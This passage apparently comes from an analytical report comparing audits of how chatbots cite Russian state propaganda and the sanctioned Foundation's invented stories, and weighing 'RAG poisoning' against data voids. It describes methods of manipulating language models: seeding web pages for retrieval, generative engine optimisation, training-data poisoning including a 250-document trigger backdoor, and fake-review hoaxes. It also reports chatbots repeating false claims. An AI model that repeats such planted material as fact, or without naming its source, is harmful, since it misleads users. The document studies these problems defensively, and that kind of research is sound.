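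Another of the seven sites was VT Foreign Policy, an American website that VIGINUM had tied to Storm-1516. Maristany de las Casas writes that the site also spreads the Foundation's content, which is a more direct connection to the Foundation than VIGINUM's findings established. DeepSeek's users could therefore have reached the Foundation's material by following a link to the site.

When the supposed journalist asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an English RT article, reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site, alongside verified sources. A filter that blocked only RT's web addresses would have missed this copy, just as a filter on the Foundation's website would miss the copies of its mining article.

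### Requests for RT and Sputnik by name

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether six chatbots would provide news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets banned under EU sanctions when asked for it, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied with RSF's requests. They compiled reviews of international news with headlines, links and word-for-word extracts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to an RSF statement quoted in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). They sometimes did this after opening web pages that explicitly described the outlets as sanctioned, so a lack of information cannot explain every case. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied when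 RSF repeated its requests. Only Meta AI refused, citing the EU sanctions, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP.

RSF took Meta AI's refusal as proof that a chatbot can comply with the sanctions. RSF asked Brussels to investigate how far OpenAI was failing in its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation on ChatGPT, and to open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at RSF's evidence.

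The test measures whether chatbots give users access to these outlets, not whether they deceive them. Someone who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from, and a chatbot that supplies them does not necessarily endorse them. RSF objects that chatbots let people in the EU get around a ban on distributing these outlets. The Insider and Blick do not say how many requests were made, so the result can be given only as a number of chatbots, not as a share of answers.

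Both name only RT and Sputnik among the outlets. The Foundation could have been one of the others, but there is no evidence that RSF asked for its articles. Meta AI's refusal also does not show that it would decline to summarise them. The distribution ban covers RT and Sputnik, while the Foundation is under an asset freeze, so a filter that Meta built around the ban would not block the Foundation's articles.

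### Questions on thinly covered subjects

The highest rates came from GDI's test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The test used subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of them and Mistral in 71 percent.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, Russia had not, and mainstream media had therefore reported nothing about it. In one answer, Mistral replied "Yes", named the Russian defence ministry as its source and added no warning. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and Russian state media, and said it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent groups monitoring the front.

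GDI counts both answers as repeating the claim, although Claude's is much better. The two models differ more in how they repeated claims. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 28 percent for Claude. Mistral flagged or contradicted the claim in 20 percent of such answers, compared with 60 percent for Claude.

Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from stating flatly that Russia held the village to saying that the available sources contained no evidence of this. A single test can give a misleading result in either direction. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and a different choice of subjects could have changed the rates considerably.

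GDI then tried a remedy similar to one ISD had recommended a year earlier, blacklisting Russian state-attributed sites or labelling them clearly. It gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims. It agreed in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, too few to show an effect. Blocking known sites may therefore remove them from an answer's links without making the answer more accurate.

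Claude used two search methods during the test, and only one produced citations, so GDI had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. Any study that counts only links could therefore miss some of a chatbot's sources.

GDI's summary of its results names TASS, RT and Sputnik as sources that Claude read, and does not mention the Foundation. GDI's finding is still relevant to the Foundation's invented stories, which also begin with little or no reliable coverage. However, GDI tested other claims, so its results do not provide a rate for these stories.

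### Election answers in three languages

By far the largest test came from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited organisation outside the alliance's command structure. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election given by Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results. "LLM grooming" means trying to influence what chatbots produce by planting material for them to find.

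The researchers found that 34.6 percent of answers in Russian cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. A Latvian citizen who asked in Russian was more than eight times as likely to get such a source as one who asked in Latvian. With this many answers, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

ISD had found little difference between languages. Russian state-attributed sources were cited in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The two results are compatible because ISD did not test Russian, the language in which Russian state media publish most, and a search in Russian brings up more of their pages. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues looked at Sweden's 2026 election for comparison, 20.9 percent of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.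 The problem therefore also exists outside Latvia, though the researchers think that Latvia's Russian-language media made it worse there.

Citations of hostile-state sources did not become more common as the election approached. The researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants choose sources, not from coordinated interference. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a late push to influence voters through chatbots, but it does not rule out a campaign that had been running steadily for years.

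The answers were generally factual, even though 34.6 percent of those in Russian cited a hostile-state source. An assistant can accurately report the date of a meeting or the text of a speech from Russian state media. The figure therefore measures exposure to such sources, and the share of answers containing falsehoods was presumably much lower.

The study's abstract does not name the Foundation. Most of the hostile citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and 1 percent were to the Pravda network, a covert group of pro-Russian websites aimed at audiences in more than 80 countries. The Foundation belongs to neither group, so these figures don't show whether the chatbots cited it. Demos did not test the chatbots in Russian, and nobody has published how often chatbots cite the Foundation in that language.

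### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table compares the four tests with the main Demos result.

| Test | What the researchers asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, July 2026 | Questions built on 50 of the Foundation's claims | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Maristany de las Casas for ISD, October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine | Answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% overall; 11% neutral, 18% biased, 24% malicious |
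| RSF, September 2026, as reported by The Insider | Requests for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets | Chatbots that supplied it | 3 of 6 readily; 5 of 6 after repeated requests |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover | Answers that repeated a contested or false claim, even if they also challenged it | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5; 71% for Mistral Large |
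| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues for the NATO centre, November 2026 | Questions related to the Latvian election | Answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian; 9.8% in English; 4.0% in Latvian |

Claude's answer about Volnoye would be counted differently under different studies' rules. GDI included it in its 70 percent because it repeated the claim. ISD and the NATO centre would also have counted it if it linked to TASS or Sputnik. Demos would probably have left it out of its 16.6 percent, because Claude warned the user that no independent source had confirmed the report.

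The opposite can happen too. Suppose a chatbot states as fact that Zelensky's friends run mining farms, and links only to the message board where a user pasted the Foundation's article. Demos would count that as a bad answer, but a researcher who counts links to state-attributed sites could easily miss it because no state owns the message board.

GDI's failure rates would be much lower if they counted only answers that presented the claim as true. Claude repeated the claim in about 90 of its 128 answers (70 percent) and presented it as true in about 25 (20 percent). Mistral presented it as true in about 44 (34 percent). Demos might also have counted answers that attributed a claim to Russia without judging it. If GDI's categories do not overlap, including these answers gives about 28 percent for Claude and 57 percent for Mistral.

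The choice of questions affects the results as much. ISD would have reported 11 percent if it had asked only neutral questions and 24 percent if it had asked only malicious ones, with the same chatbots in the same month. GDI's rate applies to subjects with little coverage, not to news questions in general.

ISD's 18 percent and Demos's 16.6 percent are close but measure different things. ISD counted links, including any in answers that rejected the Russian claim, while Demos counted answers that gave a claim credibility. The fairest comparison is between ISD's 11 percent for neutral questions and the NATO centre's 9.8 percent in English, since both are shares of answers with a certain kind of source. Even these figures come from tests of different assistants on different subjects, a year apart, and the NATO centre's definition also covers hostile states other than Russia.

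### Where the tests agree

All the tests found the problem in products from more than one company. It persisted from ISD's study in October 2025 to the NATO centre's in November 2026, although the companies replaced many of their models in that time. But some chatbots did better than others. Gemini cited few Russian sources in ISD's test, Meta AI refused RSF's requests, and Claude challenged false claims three times as often as Mistral in GDI's test. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem.

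Few of the links the researchers counted led to covert websites. ISD recorded only two links to the Pravda network, and the NATO centre's figure was similarly low, at 1 percent. The tests do not show why chatbots use Russian sources. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, attributes such citations to gaps in information, but the NATO centre found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects.

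The most consistent finding is that chatbots often leave out who is behind a source. The assistants in the NATO centre's study rarely identified state-affiliated sources. RSF found that chatbots mentioned sanctions only some of the time, and nearly a third of the answers in the Demos study did not mention sanctions. This omission matters more for the Foundation than for RT, because many Europeans already know that RT belongs to the Russian state. Someone who sees a link to the Foundation has only its name to judge it by, and the name suggests a human-rights group.

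## Why chatbots cite the Foundation: targeted pages or missing coverage

A chatbot may link to the Foundation's mining article because somebody prepared the page for chatbots to find, or because hardly anyone else has written about Bitcoin mining at Ukrainian power stations. The Demos researchers favour the first explanation. Their evidence shows that machines can easily read and use the Foundation's pages, but not that anyone built them for that purpose. A more careful experimental study supports the second explanation, but it examined other websites.

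### RAG poisoning

Demos calls its explanation "RAG poisoning", named after the retrieval step in which chatbots search the web. Miller and colleagues define it as the deliberate manipulation of online information so that AI models amplify false or misleading stories. Miller explains that the manipulators don't need access to a model or its training data because they work on the live web. According to InternetUA's summary, they put false material on credible-looking sites, which chatbots then treat as reliable.

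"Deliberate" is the hardest part of the definition to establish. A false page that a chatbot finds by accident misleads the user just as badly, but it isn't poisoning. In the laboratory, computer scientists know which documents are hostile. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, could therefore compare 432 combinations of conditions without having to prove anyone's intentions. On the open web, researchers have to infer a publisher's purpose from what it has published.

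Miller sees RAG poisoning as a political use of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of getting web pages into AI answers. He counts more than 50 companies in the business and gives a forecast that the market will grow by about 37 percent a year, to over $17 billion by 2034. According to Nilsson-Julien, Miller does not accuse these firms of working for states.

At least one marketing firm seems to have done such work for a government. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank created by a firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. No known evidence connects a commercial GEO firm with the Foundation.

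### What the Demos audit found

The 437 links that Demos counted lead to a group of sites that reinforce one another. If every link led to a copy of one of the ten articles in the test, each article would have had an average of about 44 addresses. There are probably fewer copies than that, because some links may lead to other Foundation articles, and a single site can offer the same text at several addresses.

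Demos calls this repetition "synthetic laundering". A model that finds the same accusation on five pages may treat them as five separate reports, although all five copy one text. In July 2024 NewsGuard found that 31.75 percent of the time, ten leading chatbots repeated stories linked to Storm-1516. According to Lawfare, the chatbots failed to recognise that sites such as the "Boston Times" were propaganda fronts and not local newspapers.

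The copies came about in different ways. Publishing investigations on CopyCop's sites is laundering in the full sense, but Leiroz's version of the mining article openly credits the Foundation, and the message-board user who pasted the text may just have found it interesting. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien says how many of the 437 links fall into each group. The total is good evidence that the material has spread widely, but weaker evidence that somebody planned this with chatbots in mind.

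The audit also covered how the articles are written. Miller believes that models treat their statistics, confident tone and invented attributions as signs of authority. But people also find precise figures and confident prose convincing, and the Foundation has posed as a human-rights group since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An organisation that imitates human-rights reports will fill its pages with numbers and legal references whether it expects people or machines to read them.

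Demos reports that 98 percent of the audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. Miller concludes that the operation's sites were "systematically configured for machine retrieval".

### The page setting behind the 98 percent

flyingpenguin, the blog that attacked the study in July 2026, objects that this evidence of bad intent is something a common plugin for WordPress, the website software, produces by itself. According to the blog, the Demos report treats the setting "max-snippet:-1" as a strong signal of deliberate targeting. The 98 percent figure probably counts pages with that setting.

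The setting is an instruction in a page's code that limits how many characters of the page a search engine may show under a result. Google also applies the limit to its AI summaries. A value of −1 means no limit. A page without the instruction generally has no limit either, so adding it with that value changes little. Google introduced the setting in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

The setting is common. It appears on Demos' web page for *Epistemic Security* (2026), a later report on Britain's information environment, and on its job advertisement, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*. Demos had no reason to target chatbots with a vacancy, so the setting probably applies to its whole site. The Euronews article by Nilsson-Julien also has it.

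Pages on two unrelated sites suggest that the setting comes from a plugin. The page for ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of AI answers to election questions, has a string of five instructions that includes the setting. The page for Lucas's *EA-Clarity, Please VideoCast* (2026), an introduction to the idea of geopolitics on the news site EA WorldView, has the same five in the same order. Both pages also label the estimated reading time in identical words. Two web editors are unlikely to have written all this the same way by hand. WordPress itself does not add the setting, since the page for the Centre for Geopolitics' *Navigating the results of Taiwan's 2026 elections* (2026) runs on WordPress and lacks it. These examples support the blog's explanation but don't prove that the setting is a plugin's default, and nobody has published which software the Foundation's site uses.

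The 98 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems if the instruction is a site-wide setting. If a plugin adds it to every page, 500 audited pages from one site reflect a single choice or default. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the setting is on sites that target chatbots than on other sites. Suppose, for illustration, that all sites targeting chatbots have the setting, as do 60 percent of ordinary sites. Someone who initially put the chance of deliberate targeting at 50 percent should then raise it to about 63 percent. To provide better evidence, Demos would have to audit the sites of ordinary news outlets and campaign groups for comparison, and the published accounts include no such audit.

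Demos does not appear to have replied to this objection. Miller repeated the 98 percent figure in September, about six weeks after the criticism, without mentioning it.

Given this objection, intent can't be inferred from open pages, but open pages still affect which sources chatbots find. Many newspapers block AI crawlers because they want AI companies to pay for their articles, while a propagandist is happy to give the text away. A chatbot can then find the propaganda more easily than the journalism, even if the propagandist never thought about chatbots.

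### Text that a model retrieved and text that it remembered

flyingpenguin's other objection is that the models may have remembered the Foundation's claims from training. RAG poisoning would then be the wrong explanation, since by Miller's definition it leaves the training data alone.

Mistral's answer about the mining story cannot have come from its training data, because the story is newer than the model. The 437 links are also good evidence of retrieval, since models that answer from memory often get web addresses wrong. But training data can still contribute to an answer that includes links, because a model may already lean towards a claim before it finds a link that seems to confirm it.

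Russian propaganda has reached datasets that developers use to train AI models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an investigation from April 2026, examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds roughly two billion items in each monthly release. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the network lays out its site for crawlers, with a directory of links to follow.

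Even 40,000 articles make up only one in 50,000 items in a single monthly release, and a page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter the data and remove duplicates first. DFRLab therefore looked for signs of memorisation in Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

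DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. DFRLab has therefore shown that Pravda's articles are available for training, but not that a model has learned them. The investigation does not mention the Foundation, but anyone can search Common Crawl, so a researcher could count the pages it contains from fondfbr.ru.

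DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making a model repeat a story about Zelensky as fact may take many more documents, especially if the training data also contains reliable articles that contradict it.

### Missing coverage as the rival explanation

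Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues tested the rival explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published in October 2025. NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not released all its prompts and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it.

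On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and Grok-2. They asked in English from Manchester and Bern, using the same web pages as ordinary users. In each city they ran four separate sessions with each chatbot, and they graded the resulting 416 answers by hand.

Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the kind of question. Each question received 32 answers, so the number of answers in each row of this table is 32 times the number of questions.

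| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five narrow questions taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five questions matching very specific claims on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three questions on well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Pravda's sites turned up in the chatbots' answers only where reputable coverage was scarce, the pattern a data void would produce. The researchers argue that if Pravda had succeeded in influencing the chatbots generally, its sites should have turned up in answers to every kind of question.

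The study supports its conclusion about citations better than it explains the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 answers that supported a false claim must have had a different basis, perhaps another website, the model's memory or a tendency to agree with the user. Most of the citations came from Copilot. If missing coverage were the only cause, the other three chatbots should have cited Pravda about as often, because the same gaps affected them all. How each product chooses its sources must matter too, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues concluded from the election answers in Latvia.

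The 5 percent is not directly comparable with Demos's 16.6 percent either. All of Demos's questions came from the Foundation's own articles, so they resemble the two narrow groups in the table. Demos also counted answers that treated a false claim as a legitimate part of a debate. About a third of the Pravda citations in the Harvard study appeared in such answers, which presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Under either explanation, Demos's method should produce a higher rate.

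The study covers the Pravda network, and one of its main arguments does not apply to the Foundation. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that a campaign might target particular gaps in coverage. They doubted that Pravda did so, because its sites mass-translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign looking for gaps would be more selective. The Foundation, by contrast, publishes its own investigations, some of which make new accusations.

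### How an invented story creates its own gap

The two explanations are compatible because the Foundation creates a real gap in coverage, or data void, when it invents a story. GDI describes data voids in general as blind spots that adversaries can "create and exploit".

According to The Cipher Brief, investigators for Chinese state television ran an experiment in which they posted many fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some continued for a day after the hoax became public. The investigators were certainly trying to influence chatbots, and the absence of genuine reviews certainly helped.

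On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas for the American midterm elections, a video appeared online that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Talarico was widely covered, but even for a famous person, coverage of a new accusation can be missing until journalists have had time to check it.

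A propagandist can create a gap without thinking of AI, as the KGB did with its AIDS story in the 1980s. Showing that the Foundation engaged in RAG poisoning, as Demos uses the term, would require evidence that it had AI systems in mind.

There is evidence that another Russian organisation planned to target AI systems. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The Cipher Brief's account describes "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. The documents appeared more than a year after Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, and they make deliberate targeting harder to dismiss. But they show only what one firm planned, and firms may exaggerate the likely effects of such plans to please their clients. No comparable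 document from the Foundation is public.

The current evidence suggests that missing coverage better explains why chatbots find the Foundation's stories, because it requires only an invented claim and a search engine. The copies on other sites probably help. It is unclear whether the Foundation is also trying to reach chatbots. That would not be surprising in 2026, when other Russian operators are doing so, but the page setting is very weak evidence of it.

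### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Demos could answer much of the criticism by rerunning its prompts under four conditions: with web search off, with it on as usual, with the Foundation's articles and all known copies removed from the search results, and with those articles left in and a reliable rebuttal added. With 50 claims, five models and three languages, one answer per combination under each condition would total 3,000, the same number as in the original study.

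Bad answers with search off would have to come from the model's training or its tendency to agree with the user. If chatbots gave many more bad answers with search on, retrieval would be causing the increase. Removing the Foundation's articles would show whether those pages were the cause. If adding one rebuttal corrected most of the answers, missing coverage would be a large part of the problem, whatever the Foundation intended.

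This would still not show whether the articles' style matters. To test that, researchers could write a plainer version of the mining article, with the same accusations but fewer figures and more hedging, put both versions into a closed collection of documents, and see which one models more often repeated as fact. If there was no difference, the features in Demos's audit would have no effect on the models' answers. The researchers would need to repeat the test with different amounts of reliable coverage, because style may matter only when a model has no better sources.

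The history of the Foundation's website might show what it intended, which experiments on models cannot do. Web archives may have old copies of the site, fondfbr.ru. If copies from 2021 already have the max-snippet setting, nobody added it for ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. If the setting appeared later, on its own and without a change of software, Demos's interpretation would become more plausible.

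### Labels, exclusion lists and better coverage

If the Foundation and its partners are publishing pages for chatbots to use, the obvious remedy is for developers to block those pages with exclusion lists. The Foundation would be easy to list because the EU has already named it and its web address. DFRLab notes that a developer can block a site when a chatbot is answering, but that text a model has learned stays in it until the company retrains it. Developers would therefore also have to filter archives such as Common Crawl before training.

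Blocking a list of sites works poorly against copies posted elsewhere, and blocking a whole message board because of one user's post would be excessive. GDI's trial of an exclusion list also suggests that removing the listed sites may not make chatbots' answers more accurate.

Defences that examine a page's text as well as its address may do better. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests models that retrieve ordinary-looking pages optimised to spread false information. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple defence made the false pages much less successful, with little loss of usefulness in the answers. This is a benchmark result, and nobody has reported trying the defence on the Foundation's articles.

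If missing coverage is the main cause, the remedy is more coverage. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting good journalism and research, and want search engines to work with news organisations to fill gaps in advance. A single clear rebuttal of the mining story, in English, French and German, could improve the answers of every chatbot that searches the web. But a false story takes much less work to produce than a rebuttal. Storm-1516 alone has published more than 190 false stories since 2023, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Cipher Brief, and in the spring of 2026 new material appeared almost daily, faster than fact-checkers can rebut it.

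Source labels are useful under either explanation. A chatbot that cites the Foundation should mention that Prigozhin founded it and that the EU has sanctioned it for information manipulation, so that users can judge the mining story with that in mind. Labels can cover copies better than exclusion lists can, because some copies, like Leiroz's, name the Foundation in the text. Chatbots rarely provide such labels. Of the 30 answers in the Harvard study that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

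A related measure is to warn users when a search finds little reliable information. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show banners for such searches and pass the warnings on to chatbots. GDI similarly wants chatbots to make clear when no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim. For the meat story, the chatbot would report that the accusation comes only from the Foundation and sites that repeat it. The warning would sometimes appear on a true story that a small newspaper published first, but it would do little harm, since it would be accurate and would disappear once other outlets confirmed the story.

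The two camps disagree more sharply about who should act. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that AI companies have no commercial reason to deal with manipulation that most customers never see, and wants governments to make protection a national security requirement. Alyukov and colleagues are more concerned about exaggerating the threat, which can reduce trust in the media generally and increase support for repressive policies. They also want AI companies to give researchers better access for audits and to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Those data would show how often people outside studies ask about the Foundation's stories. Governments should know this before deciding how much regulation the problem justifies.
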